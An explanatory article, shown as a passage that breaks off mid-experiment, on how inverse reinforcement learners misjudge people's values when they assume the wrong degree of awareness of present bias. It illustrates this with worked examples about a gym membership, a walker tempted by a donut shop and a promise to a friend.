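# How Reward Learners Go Wrong When They Misjudge People's Awareness of Their Own Present Bias

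## Present bias, awareness of it, and how a reward learner reads behaviour

Present bias is the tendency to give what happens now extra weight over everything that happens later. A person with this bias can sincerely decide on Monday to exercise on Tuesday, then skip it when Tuesday comes, although nothing about the exercise has changed. Economists and psychologists use the idea to explain procrastination, overspending and failed attempts to quit smoking. People with the bias differ in whether they anticipate it. Some plan as if their future choices will follow today's wishes, while others expect to give in and plan around it.

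That difference matters for inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program, called a reward learner, infers what people value from what they do. The program needs an assumption about how values lead to behaviour. For a present-biased person, that assumption must include how far the person foresees the bias. If this part is wrong, the program may infer a taste or an aversion that the person does not have.

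### How a preference reverses

Someone who would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow may well prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, since one more day seems to matter little after a month's wait. But when the 30th day arrives, the choice is between $100 now and $110 tomorrow, and the person takes the $100. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) uses this pair of choices to introduce the inconsistency that a reward learner has to handle.

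Exponential discounting, the textbook model of impatience, cannot produce this reversal. It multiplies the value of a reward by the same factor, δ (delta), for every day of delay, so day 31 compares to day 30 exactly as tomorrow compares to today, and anyone who prefers the $100 in one pair prefers it in the other. The economist Robert Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed that people who keep reconsidering a plan will always confirm it only if they discount at a constant rate. Exponential discounting also gets the size of short-run impatience wrong. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, imagine a man who cares 1 percent more about today than about tomorrow. Under the exponential model, he would give a day one year away a weight of 0.99 to the power 365, which is under 3 percent of today's, but people care more about next year than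 that.

Two other formulas do allow reversals. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting gives rewards now, one period from now, two periods from now and so on the weights

1, βδ, βδ², βδ³, …

β (beta) is the factor by which the person shrinks all later rewards relative to immediate ones, and β = 1 means no bias. With β = 0.9 and no further discounting for delay (δ = 1), $110 tomorrow counts as $99, so the person takes $100 today instead. If both payments are moved a month later, they count as $90 and $99, and the person prefers the $110. Phelps and Pollak first used these weights in 1968 to describe how one generation values the next (Ericson and Laibson, *Intertemporal Choice*, 2018). Laibson later applied them to a single person.

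Hyperbolic discounting, the older proposal from psychology, gives a reward at delay d the weight

1/(1 + kd)

where k sets how steeply value falls. With k = 1 and delays in days, tomorrow's $110 counts as $55 against $100 today, while a month ahead the comparison is $3.44 against $3.23 in favour of waiting.

The formulas differ in when the person changes their mind. With the numbers above, the hyperbolic discounter switches to the $100 nine days before it falls due, whereas the quasi-hyperbolic discounter prefers the $110 until the $100 is available immediately. O'Donoghue and Rabin say that economists adopted the β, δ version largely because it is easier to work with. Many researchers now think it also describes people's psychology more accurately, though few experiments have compared the two directly. O'Donoghue and Rabin also caution, about examples like this one, that discounting applies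 to enjoyment and effort, not to payments. Someone with money in the bank can spend today regardless of when a cheque arrives, so the dollars here are best read as units of pleasure.

Ericson and Laibson prefer the term "present-focused" for the wider family of preferences that includes present bias, arguing that "bias" prejudges the behaviour as a mistake.

### What people expect of their later selves

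Economists usually model a present-biased person as a series of selves, one per period, each of which controls only the choices made in its own period. Today's self therefore has to predict what tomorrow's self will do. A discount formula gives the weights that today's self puts on outcomes, but it leaves out this prediction.

Strotz distinguished the main possibilities. A person who does not recognise the inconsistency makes plans and breaks them; he called this person a "spendthrift". Someone who does recognise it can either use commitment, which means removing a later option or attaching a penalty to it in advance, or choose the best plan that their later selves will actually carry out. Pollak analysed both kinds of belief in 1968, but for decades afterwards most papers adopted one or the other. In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin complained that authors stated their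 assumption about beliefs without arguing for it, and compared the two assumptions while holding the bias fixed.

The following year the same pair supplied the notation that makes the comparison exact. In *Choice and Procrastination* (2000), O'Donoghue and Rabin write β̂ ("beta-hat") for the β that a person expects their future selves to have:

- A naive person expects no present bias in future choices, so β̂ = 1.
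- A sophisticated person predicts the bias correctly, so β̂ = β.
- A partially naive person expects some bias but too little, so β̂ lies between β and 1.

People can also overestimate their own present bias. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) includes an analysis of planners who do this.

A sophisticated person foresees their own present bias but still wants the immediate reward as much as a naive person with the same β, and sometimes the two make the same choice. Jason Collins gives an example in the textbook chapter *Sophisticated present bias*, with β and δ both at 0.95 and a choice between $100 next week and $110 in two weeks that can be revised next week. Today the $110 looks better, with a discounted value of 94.31 against 90.25. Next week the $100 will look better, at 100 against 99.28. Both people take the $100, which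 surprises only the naive one, so an observer who saw only the final choice could not tell them apart.

### One discount formula, three behaviours

Often, though, awareness does change what people do. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives a small example. On the first day, a person can buy a gym membership, for a reward of −1, or go home, for a reward of 0. On the second day, a person who bought the membership can exercise or go home. Exercising gives a reward of −16 that day and 30 on the third day. The person discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so rewards today, tomorrow and the day after have weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

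On the first day, buying and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which beats going home. On the second day, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home beats it. The formula has now done all it can, and it still does not determine the person's behaviour:

- A naive person buys the membership, expecting to use it, and then goes home.
- A sophisticated person sees on the first day that the membership would go unused, and saves the 1.
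- A "resolute" person, Skalse and Abate's third type, sticks to the first day's preferences whatever happens, and so buys and exercises.

Evans and colleagues put the difference between the first two into a single term of a recursion. Let U(s, a) be the reward for taking action a in situation s. A planner who looks at that action from a distance of d periods values it at

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + the expected value of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

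where s′ is the situation that follows and a′ is what the planner expects to do there. Everything turns on where a′ comes from. The naive planner simulates the next self at delay d + 1, that is, as someone who will weigh the options from today's distance. The sophisticated planner simulates the next self at delay 0, as someone for whom that moment is the present. Both then value the predicted action at delay d + 1, because both care about it from where they stand now.

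In the gym example, the naive planner predicts that they will exercise on the second day, because −16/2 + 30/3 = 2 is greater than 0. The sophisticated planner predicts that they will go home, because −16 + 30/2 = −1 is less than 0. When the second day comes, d is 0 for both people, so both go home, as only the sophisticated planner predicted.

If the person has quasi-hyperbolic weights instead, the example can easily include partial naivety. With β = 0.5 and δ = 1, exercising on the day is worth −16 + 0.5 × 30 = −1, so this person goes home too. But on the first day, the person expects to exercise if β̂ × 30 exceeds 16, or β̂ is above about 0.53. Someone with β̂ = 0.6 is much nearer to sophistication than to complete naivety, but still buys the membership and wastes it, just as a completely naive person would.

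Reward learning could long ignore people's awareness of their own present bias because most of the field assumed exponential discounting. Skalse and Abate prove that under that assumption the naive, sophisticated and resolute plans are all optimal, so awareness makes no difference. Under any other discount function, the designer of a learner has to choose which type to assume. Even the "sophisticated" type can be ambiguous, because a later self may be indifferent between two actions, and an earlier self's best choice can depend on which one the later self takes. Skalse and Abate resolve this by assuming that the person chooses among equally good actions with equal probability.

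### From behaviour back to rewards

People make mistakes when carrying out a plan, and a learner whose model allowed none would rule out every reward function at the first mistake. The usual remedy is softmax choice, also known as Boltzmann rationality. The person picks each action with probability proportional to e raised to the power α × (value of the action), so better options are more likely but never certain. At α = 0 the choice is random, and mistakes become rarer as α increases. At α = 3, a person choosing between two options whose values differ by 1 takes the better one about 95 percent of the time.

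Softmax makes large mistakes rarer than small ones, but it can't represent mistakes that consistently go in one direction. It also assumes people know a lot about their options. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that a perfect Boltzmann (softmax) chooser would need exact estimates of every action's value. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day and wishes to quit. A model that treats every departure from optimal behaviour as random error may predict the next cigarette very well and still be wrong about what the smoker values.

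Given a rule for choices, inference is an application of Bayes' theorem:

P(rewards | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | rewards) × P(rewards)

The last factor is the prior, which is what the learner considers likely before seeing any behaviour. The factor before it is the probability that a person with those rewards would behave as observed. To compute that probability, the learner needs an observation model, which is an assumption about how rewards produce behaviour. The model includes discounting and softmax noise. It also includes awareness, because naive and sophisticated people with identical rewards and identical bias choose differently. Evans and colleagues therefore describe a person by several unknowns: utilities, beliefs about the world, the discount parameter k, the noise parameter α, and a type Y that records whether the person discounts and, if so, whether they are naive or sophisticated.

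In the gym example, the learner's conclusion can depend heavily on Y. Suppose the learner knows everything about the person except the benefit of exercise, which is either 30 or 12 with equal prior probability. We use α = 3 and, as in Skalse and Abate's models, assume that slips affect what the person does but not the forecasts they act on. The table gives the probability the learner ends up assigning to a benefit of 30.

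| Observed behaviour | Learner assumes a naive person | Learner assumes a sophisticated person |
|---|---|---|
| Goes home without buying | 5% | 50% |
| Buys, then goes home | 95% | 49% |

In the first row, the person goes home at once without buying. A naive person values buying at 1 if the benefit is 30 and at −1 if it is 12, because at 12 even their first-day plan is to skip the exercise. Going home is therefore a slip with a 5 percent chance if the benefit is 30, and the expected choice if it is 12. A sophisticated person values buying at −1 in both cases, because they know they would not use the membership, so their refusal to buy reveals nothing about the benefit. In the second row, the purchase is strong evidence that the person is naive and wants to get fit, since a sophisticated person would buy only by a slip.

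A sophisticated person who values exercise at 30 will most likely go home without buying. A learner that wrongly assumes the person is naive then assigns 95 percent probability to the hypothesis that they care little about fitness, rising to 99.8 percent after a second identical visit. This mismatch between the observation model and how the person chooses is called misspecification, and more data of the same kind strengthens the error. The opposite mistake misleads the learner more slowly in this example. A naive person who wants to get fit keeps buying and going home, and a learner that assumes sophistication treats each purchase as noise. After ten rounds, its probability for the higher benefit has fallen from 50 percent to 38 percent. The difference in speed depends on this gym's numbers, so it doesn't show that one mistake is generally milder than the other.

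We judge such errors by long-run value, the total reward of an outcome with no extra weight on the present. For buying and exercising, this is 30 − 16 − 1 = 13. O'Donoghue and Rabin favour this criterion, though they acknowledge that economists have not agreed on one. But Strotz thought of a person over time as "an infinity of individuals", none of whom obviously speaks for the whole person, and Ericson and Laibson still list the choice of criterion as an open question.

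A learner doesn't have to fix Y in advance. Evans and colleagues infer it together with the rewards, and their test case is a walker on a small street map who passes a donut shop on the way to a vegetarian café. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), however, raises the more basic question of whether behaviour identifies a person's bias at all.

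## A walker who gives in to the donut shop, read as someone who foresaw it

Alice is looking for lunch in a neighbourhood with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of the same donut chain. She takes the shortest route towards the café, but turns left a few steps before it and eats at a donut shop. Evans and colleagues point out that this route is a poor choice whichever place she prefers. If she wanted a donut, the other branch was closer to where she started, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept walking.

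In the paper's explanation, Alice is naive. From her starting point she prefers the café, and she does not predict that she will want the donut more once she is next to the shop. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated. She foresees giving in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. If that route were closed, Beth would go straight to a second, nearer donut shop, unless she valued the café enough to predict, correctly, that she could walk past the first one.

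Now suppose that a reward learner watches Alice and assumes that she plans the way Beth does.

### The map, with numbers

On the map in the online textbook *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, the nearer donut shop is 4 steps from the start and the second is 5. The café is 7 steps away by the direct street and 9 by the detour. Each meal has two rewards, one on arrival for the taste and another a step later for how the person feels afterwards.

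The textbook leaves it as an exercise to find a single set of rewards that produces both walks. In one set that works, a donut gives 10 on arrival and −10 a step later, the café gives 0 on arrival and 8 a step later, and walking gives 0. Both people discount hyperbolically with k = 1.

| Position | Nearer donut shop | Second donut shop | Café by the direct street | Café by the detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
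| At the start | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Next to the second donut shop | out of reach | 1.67 | 1.60 | out of reach |

At the start, the second shop's donut is 5 steps away and its after-effects are 6 steps away, so together they are worth 10/6 − 10/7 = 0.24. The café is 8 steps away and worth 8/9 = 0.89, so Alice heads for the café. Four steps later, the donut and its after-effects are worth 10/2 − 10/3 = 1.67 and the café is worth 8/5 = 1.60, so she turns left. Beth reaches the fork two steps from the start knowing that she would end up at the donut shop if she took the direct street. From the fork, the donut and its after-effects are worth 10/4 − 10/5 = 0.5 and the café by the detour is worth 8/9 = 0.89, so she takes the detour.

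These numbers can't change much without changing the walk. If the café's reward were below 3, Alice would have gone to the nearer donut shop, and if it were above 8.3, she would have resisted the second one. Similarly, when Evans and colleagues ran their own inference on the walk, they found that either Alice's choices are very noisy or she is naive, and that if she is naive, the café must be worth more to her than the donut, but not much more. They also note that the walk is fairly unlikely even for a naive person, because it requires a narrow range of rewards.

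### A street with two decisions

A smaller version lets us work through all of the learner's arithmetic. At a corner, the walker chooses between the direct street and a detour. The street passes a donut shop, where the walker can go in or carry on to the café. The detour leads only to the café.

The walker has quasi-hyperbolic weights with β = 0.5 and δ = 1. A donut gives +10 at once and −10 later. The café gives V = 8 later. The detour gives −2 after the walker leaves the corner, so β halves that too.

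At the shop door, the donut is worth 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the café 0.5 × 8 = 4. At the corner everything still lies ahead, and the ranking is different:

- the street, ending in a donut: 0.5 × (10 − 10) = 0
- the street, ending at the café: 0.5 × 8 = 4
- the detour: 0.5 × (8 − 2) = 3

A naive walker expects to pass the shop, so they value the street at 4 and the detour at 3, and take the street. At the door, giving in is worth 5 and walking on is worth 4, so they give in. A sophisticated walker foresees this, values the street at 0 and the detour at 3, and takes the detour. In long-run value, the naive walker gets 0 and the sophisticated walker gets 6, while the naive walker's original plan would have given 8.

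As with the gym membership, a walker need only be partly naive to act like Alice. With these numbers, anyone whose β̂ is above 5/9 (about 0.56) expects to resist the donut and takes the same walk.

### What the learner concludes about the café

Suppose the learner knows all of this except V, which it takes to be 0, 4, 8 or 12 with equal probability. It sees one walk, down the street and into the donut shop. It uses softmax choice with α = 2, so the chance of taking one of two options is

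1/(1 + e^(−2 × (value of this option − value of the other)))

An advantage of 1 gives a probability of 0.88, and an advantage of 3 gives 0.998. The walker's forecasts here allow for slips, as in Evans and colleagues' planning model but unlike in the gym example.

We start with the true value, V = 8, and assume the walker is sophisticated. At the door, they would choose the donut with probability 0.88, leaving a 12 percent chance of reaching the café. From the corner, the street is therefore worth 0.12 × 4 = 0.48, while the detour is worth 3. The walker would take the street with probability 1/(1 + e^(2 × 2.52)) = 0.0064. Multiplying by 0.88 gives a probability of 0.0056 for the whole walk.

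The same steps for each value of V give:

| V | Donut at the door | Value of street at the corner | Value of detour at the corner | Takes the street | Whole walk | Learner's probability for V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | −1 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.005 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 3 | 0.0064 | 0.0056 | 0.005 |
| 12 | 0.12 | 5.28 | 5 | 0.64 | 0.076 | 0.07 |

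Each entry in the last column is the entry before it divided by that column's sum, 1.08. The learner's probability for the true value has fallen from 0.25 to 0.005, and its probability that the café is worth nothing to this person is now 0.81.

A learner that assumes the walker is naive does the same calculation with one change. It assumes that the walker at the corner predicts the choice at the door using the preferences held at the corner, under which the donut is worth 0 and the café is worth half of V.

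| V | Donut at the door | Value of street at the corner | Takes the street | Whole walk | Learner's probability for V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 1.96 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 4.00 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| 12 | 0.12 | 6.00 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

With the correct assumption, the learner gives the true value a probability of only 0.29. From one walk, it can infer that the café is probably not worth 12, since a person who valued it that much would usually have resisted the donut shop, but it learns little about the other three values. Here, the correct assumption mainly keeps the learner from becoming confident in a wrong value.

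The naive model learns so little partly because the small street has no nearer donut shop. In the full map, walking away from that shop is evidence of wanting the café. If we add the nearer shop as a third option at the corner, worth 0 from there like any other distant donut, the naive model's probability for V = 8 rises to 0.35 and its probability for V = 0 drops to 0.21. The sophisticated model still gives the true value a probability of less than 0.01.

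These figures stay about the same if the walker's forecasts leave out slips. The sophisticated model then gives V = 8 a probability of 0.002 and V = 0 a probability of 0.80. The timing of the detour's cost matters more. If the walker felt the whole cost of 2 at the corner, the probabilities would be 0.02 and 0.60, so the learner would be less confident but still badly wrong.

As in the gym example, more data doesn't correct the error. A naive walker with V = 8 who makes this trip many times ends up in the donut shop on 78 percent of days. On 10 percent they take the street and get past the shop, and on the remaining 12 percent they take the detour by a slip, so they eat at the café on more than one day in five. But a learner that assumes sophistication becomes more and more certain that V = 0, because none of the other three values makes such frequent trips to the donut shop likely enough.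 Its odds for V = 0 over the runner-up, V = 12, roughly double with each walk on average. A learner that assumes naivety converges on V = 8 from the same record.

### Why a different β does not help

The learner took β = 0.5 as known. Even if it could adjust β, it would find no value at which a sophisticated person who values the café at 8 makes this walk, except by a slip.

A sophisticated walker who would give in at the donut shop knows this at the corner. From there, the donut is worth β × (10 − 10) = 0 and the detour is worth β × (V − 2). β scales the detour's value but cannot change its sign, so if V is 8, the detour beats the donut for every β above zero. The walker takes the street only if β is high enough for them to resist the donut at the door, which requires 8β to exceed 10 − 10β, or β above 5/9. In that case they continue to the café. With a lower β they take the detour, so no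 β above zero leads them to the donut.

Slips make the walk possible without making it likely. The table shows how probable it is, according to the sophisticated model, for someone with V = 8:

| β | Probability of the walk |
|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.006 |
| 0.59 | 0.13 |
| 0.7 | 0.005 |

The small peak at 0.59 describes someone who nearly always intends to resist but gives in at the door. The better fit, near zero, describes someone who cares almost only about the present moment. At the corner there is nothing to enjoy yet, so both routes are worth about 0 to this person, who chooses the first turn almost at random. That poorly explains a walk that began with a plan. For comparison, the naive model with β = 0.5 gives the walk a probability of 0.78.

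A learner that infers β and V together therefore still goes wrong. If it starts with β equally likely to be 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, a learner using the sophisticated model ends up assigning probability 0.74 to V = 0 and 0.05 to V = 8, and most of that 0.05 comes from the near-random walker with β = 0.1. A learner that ignores present bias altogether, fixing β at 1, does worse, putting more than 99 percent on V = 0.

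The argument holds only if the detour's penalty of 2 comes after the corner. If it came immediately, the detour would be worth 8β − 2, which is negative for β below 0.25. A walker with such a β would foresee the donut and decide that avoiding it wasn't worth the trouble. The full map rules out this explanation because it has a nearer donut shop. With hyperbolic discounting and the rewards above, a donut 4 steps away is worth more at the start than an identical one 5 steps away, for any k above zero, so a sophisticated person who foresaw ending up with a donut would have gone to the nearer shop. Without slips, then, no discount rate or value for the café produces Alice's walk in a sophisticated person.

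### The explanations that remain

A learner committed to sophistication has to account for the walk in some other way, and each way gets something wrong about Alice.

The simplest explanation is that Alice doesn't care much for the café. On the small street, this fits her choice whenever V is below 2, because the café is then not worth the detour. The learner assigned most of its probability to this range. It inferred that she knew from the start she would have a donut and was content with that, when she had actually set out for somewhere else.

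On the full map, indifference to the café can't explain why Alice skipped the nearer donut shop. If the learner allows the two branches to differ, it can conclude that she likes the second one better, an explanation that Evans and colleagues consider. The preference would have to be strong. On the small street with V = 8, a sophisticated walker would choose the street for the donut only if that donut had a long-run value above 6, while the same chain's donut at the nearer branch has a value of 0. A learner that allows for false beliefs can use a milder explanation, that Alice wanted a donut and didn't know the nearer branch was open.

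The learner can also explain the walk as a slip. V = 12 remains plausible in the first table because a person who values the café that highly could reasonably take the street expecting to get past the shop, and then fail to. If the learner is sure that V is 8, it has to infer either a much less likely slip at the corner or that the person is erratic in general. At α = 0 both choices are coin tosses, so the walk has a probability of 0.25, about 44 times its probability under the sophisticated model at α = 2. But a learner that infers she is this erratic can predict little of what Alice will do next, although her behaviour is quite regular.

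Finally, a learner that lets tastes vary over time can explain Alice's walk as a change of mind. Someone who values the café at 12 when they reach the corner will probably take the street, and if that value has dropped to 0 by the time they reach the donut shop's door, they will almost certainly go in. That gives the walk a probability of 0.64, against 0.08 for someone who values the café at 12 throughout. I find this the most tempting misreading, because something about Alice did change between the corner and the door. She got closer to the donut, but her rewards for both places stayed the same. If someone put her back at the corner tomorrow, she would set out for the café again. A learner that had inferred a loss of interest in the café would not predict that.

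The learner could avoid choosing among these by treating awareness as unknown too, as Evans and colleagues do. If it starts with even odds between a naive and a sophisticated walker, with β = 0.5 and the same four values of V as before, this one walk raises the probability of naive to 71 percent. The evidence is moderate because the sophisticated model can still explain the walk by setting V = 0. If the learner already knew that V was 8, the same walk would favour the naive model by about 138 to 1. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of inference to biases in what people pay attention to.

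### A promise to a friend

The same misreading can arise in a problem without a map. In slides on their work, Evans and colleagues describe someone who can promise a friend prompt comments on a paper. Not promising carries no penalty. After promising, the person incurs a tiny penalty for each day of delay, and writing the comments takes a day of tedious work, with a penalty of 1. The person then gets a reward R for every day left before the friend submits the paper, because earlier comments are more useful.

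The person promises on the first day and then does nothing for the remaining seven days, which is worse than never having promised. A naive person can easily end up doing this, because when they promise, they believe they will do the work the next day, and the next day they again believe they will do it the day after.

Evans and colleagues gave this record to two learners and asked each to infer R. One assumed the person had no present bias, while the other allowed for either an unbiased person or a naive one. Both inferred that helping the friend was worth little, but the learner that allowed for naivety inferred a higher value, because steep discounting could explain some of the idleness. The first learner also had to conclude that the person's choices were very noisy, because an unbiased person who made no mistakes would accept the small daily penalty of an open promise only if they were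 going to keep it.

A learner that allowed for present bias but assumed sophistication would have the same trouble explaining the first day. Someone who foresaw a week of putting the work off would not have made the promise, so the learner would have to treat the promise as a mistake, even though it is the best evidence in the record that this person wanted to help.

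## A walker who takes a detour, read as someone who foresees no temptation

Beth reaches the same corner as the naive walker in the last example, with the same rewards and β of 0.5. She foresees that the donut would tempt her, so she takes the detour, which avoids the donut shop but reduces her total reward by 2. She then eats at the café, which is worth 8 to her.

A learner that assumes the walker is naive cannot represent her detour as a way to avoid temptation. A naive walker, or a partly aware one who expects to resist the donut, plans to reach the café by either route, so the detour would only make her walk longer.

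### Why no discount rate explains the detour

From the corner, a naive walker values the street at 8β and the detour at (8 − 2)β = 6β. The street is ahead by 2β, which is positive for every β above zero. With softmax choice at α = 2, the probability of taking the detour is therefore

1/(1 + e^(4β))

A walker who foresees no temptation would take the detour with a probability of 12 percent at β = 0.5 and 2 percent at β = 1. Lowering β brings this probability closer to 50 percent but never above it, so the best fit is again someone with a β near zero who picks a route almost at random.

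Changing the rewards for the two meals doesn't help explain the detour either. The street is shorter and leads to everything the detour does, plus a donut. Naive walkers believe their later choices will follow today's wishes, so they never expect an extra option to hurt them. Apart from occasional mistakes, they take the street whatever the café and the donut are worth.

The naive model therefore learns almost nothing about the café from this walk. If the learner starts with V, the café's value, equally likely to be 0, 4, 8 or 12, all four probabilities stay close to 25 percent. Under the sophisticated model, the probability that V = 0 drops to 5 percent, because a person who didn't care about the café would not take a longer route to get there, and the probability of the true value, 8, rises to 42 percent. The wrong assumption produced false evidence about the café in the previous example,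 whereas here it makes the learner discard real evidence and leaves the detour unexplained.

### An invented dislike of the street

The obvious explanation for the detour is something unpleasant about the direct street, such as traffic. Suppose the learner includes a penalty a for walking along that street. It assigns equal probability to a being 0, 2 or 4 and, for simplicity, is given the true value of V, which is 8. Beth's true a is 0. This penalty, like the one for taking the detour, comes after the corner, so β halves it.

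A naive walker then values the street at 0.5 × (8 − a) and the detour at 3. If a is 0, the street is worth 4, and the walker takes the detour only by mistake, with a probability of 0.12. If a is 2, the routes are worth the same, and the probability is 0.5. If a is 4, the street is worth 2, and the probability is 0.88. The learner divides each of these probabilities by their sum, 1.50, to get its new probabilities for a.

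In the sophisticated model, the dislike doesn't change the choice at the shop door, because by then the walker has already put up with the street. From the corner, the street is therefore worth the earlier 0.48 minus half of a, and the detour easily beats that whatever a is.

| Dislike a | Value of street, naive model | Takes the detour | Naive model's probability for a | Value of street, sophisticated model | Takes the detour | Sophisticated model's probability for a |
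|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.994 | 0.332 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.52 | 0.999 | 0.334 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.59 | −1.52 | 0.9999 | 0.334 |

After one walk, the learner that assumes naivety raises its probability that Beth dislikes the street at all from 0.67 to 0.92. The learner that assumes sophistication stays at its prior of 0.67, because someone avoiding the donut shop would take the detour whether or not she disliked the street.

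Repeated detours make the gap much wider. Each further detour multiplies the naive model's odds for the strongest dislike over no dislike by 7.4. After five detours, it assigns 94 percent probability to a = 4 and less than 1 in 20,000 to the truth. The sophisticated model moves towards the truth, but very slowly, because its only evidence is the rare day when Beth slips and takes the street. Doubling its odds for no dislike over a mild one takes about a hundred walks on average.

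The limit of 4 also makes the naive model look better than it is. Without it, a learner would estimate a at about 7, because a naive walker would need a dislike that strong to take the detour on more than 99 percent of days, as Beth does. That estimate would mean that walking down an ordinary street is nearly as bad for her as lunch at the café is good.

This result doesn't depend much on the details. If the learner also infers β, treating 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 as equally likely at the start, it still assigns a probability of 0.89 to the walker having some dislike after one walk. If the walker felt both the detour's cost and the dislike in full at the corner, that probability would be 0.99. A learner that considers naive and sophisticated walkers equally likely ends up at 0.75, which is closer to the prior, but the naive half of its model still moves it in the wrong direction.

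### Long walks, noodles and noise

A taste for long walks explains Beth's detour just as well as a dislike of the street. Only the difference between the two routes matters at the corner, so a bonus of 2 for the detour has the same effect as a penalty of 2 for the street. A learner that allows for both, each with a value of 0, 2 or 4, can't distinguish them from this choice. It raises the probability of each from 0.67 to 0.78 and lowers the probability that Beth has neither from 0.11 to 0.02.

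The false preference the learner infers depends on what else distinguishes the longer route. In the simulations of *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), a sophisticated agent avoids a small, tempting reward by taking a longer and more dangerous path. An observer who assumed the agent was naive could conclude that it enjoys danger.

On the full map, a false belief could also explain Beth's detour. Her longer route passes the noodle shop, and Evans and colleagues consider a version in which that shop is closed. She may have wanted noodles, found the shop closed and settled for the café. If their model assumes she firmly expected the shop to be open, the route is most plausible when she also likes noodles a lot. If she didn't expect it to be open, the route provides no information about whether she likes noodles.

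Noise is the weakest of these explanations, at least once the learner has data from a few walks. If the walker decides by coin toss at the corner, the detour has a probability of 0.5, about four times its probability under the naive model at α = 2 with no dislike. But five detours in a row have a probability of only 3 percent under coin tossing, so a learner that can infer either noise or a dislike will soon infer the dislike.

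The sophisticated model can also misread a detour. On the small street, foresight explains the detour only if V lies between 2 and 10. Below 2 the café isn't worth the detour, and above 10 Beth could trust herself to walk past the donut. Evans and colleagues found a similar constraint on the full map, where the café's value and the discount rate have to rise together. The upper limit assumes that walking past a donut takes no effort for anyone able to do it. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2018) drops that assumption. In its model, a fast, impulsive system proposes actions, and a slower, deliberate one can override them, with more effort the more the impulsive system has to forgo. The simulated walkers go around a donut to reach a kale smoothie, and in one version they stay very far from the donut, partly to avoid the effort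 of resisting it. Someone like that might take the detour even if she would have resisted the donut. A learner that assumed she took it because she expected to give in would then underestimate how much she wanted the café.

### Detours people really take

People do arrange their routes and habits this way. Marathia, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking willpower in unassisted smoking cessation*, interviewed 32 people in Scotland who had quit smoking without professional help or medication. Avoiding triggers for the urge to smoke was among their common techniques, and the paper gives staying away from shops that sell cigarettes as an example. Simply refusing a cigarette in the moment made up only 1 percent of the data. The sample contains only people who succeeded, and the interviewers asked directly about avoidance, so the study can't show how common such detours are among smokers in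 general.

Recovering gamblers in *‘I Battle With This Gambling Addiction Every Day’* also told researchers that they kept away from areas with gambling venues and rearranged their daily routines. In *I Don’t Have Any Limits*, a 48-year-old woman who gambles recommends going to a restaurant and never to a bar restaurant, which may have gambling machines, in order "to stay away from temptation first".

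Suppose a recommendation system had only her record of restaurants and assumed that people foresee no temptation. It would probably infer that she dislikes bars, and it would correctly predict where she'll eat next week. But the machines tempt her, and she might be glad of a bar without any.

Some reward learners have parameters that could easily absorb this mistake. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a system that learned route preferences from about 110 million trips. Its largest version has 360 million parameters, including one for every link in the road network. These per-link parameters are good for correcting errors in the map. In Nottingham, for instance, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that never closes, and the system corrected this from the routes people took. The same kind of parameter could also record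 a habitual detour around a temptation as a penalty on a perfectly good street. The system's model of drivers doesn't include discounting, so it couldn't represent the temptation itself.

In practice the risk there is small, because the system pools trips from so many drivers that one person's habit would have little effect. The risk would be larger in a personalised version, which the paper suggests as future work. The paper also says that the system will learn some rewards that don't reflect what users really want, but it attributes this to noisy and suboptimal routes in general and doesn't discuss temptation.

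### How people explain the two walks

Most people who watched Beth would be able to guess what she was doing. Evans and colleagues tested this in three experiments, using Alice's walk to the donut shop and Beth's detour on the full map.

In the first experiment, 120 people each saw either Alice's walk or Beth's. They were told that the walker had accurate knowledge of the restaurants, and they had seen two earlier outings that suggested a preference for the café. They then rated four explanations of the walk on a scale from 1 to 3. These were the explanations that people had written most often in a pilot study that let them answer in their own words. For Alice, the explanations were that the donut tempted her, that she wanted variety, that she preferred donuts, or that the café was too far. For Beth, they were that she was avoiding temptation, that she wanted variety, that she liked the walk,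 or that she wanted to try the noodle shop.

People rated temptation highest as an explanation for Alice's behavior and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's. They also considered the long-walk explanation and found it less convincing. But they knew that the walker had taken efficient routes to the café on earlier outings, which makes it hard to believe that the walker dislikes direct streets or loves long walks. A learner that sees only the detour lacks this evidence.

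In the second experiment, the judges saw only a single walk, without the earlier outings or the assurance that the walker knew which places were open. The two donut shops could differ in quality, and in Beth's case the noodle shop was closed. This time the judges wrote their own explanations, 31 for Alice's walk and 40 for Beth's, and the researchers sorted them into temptation, false belief, preference and other.

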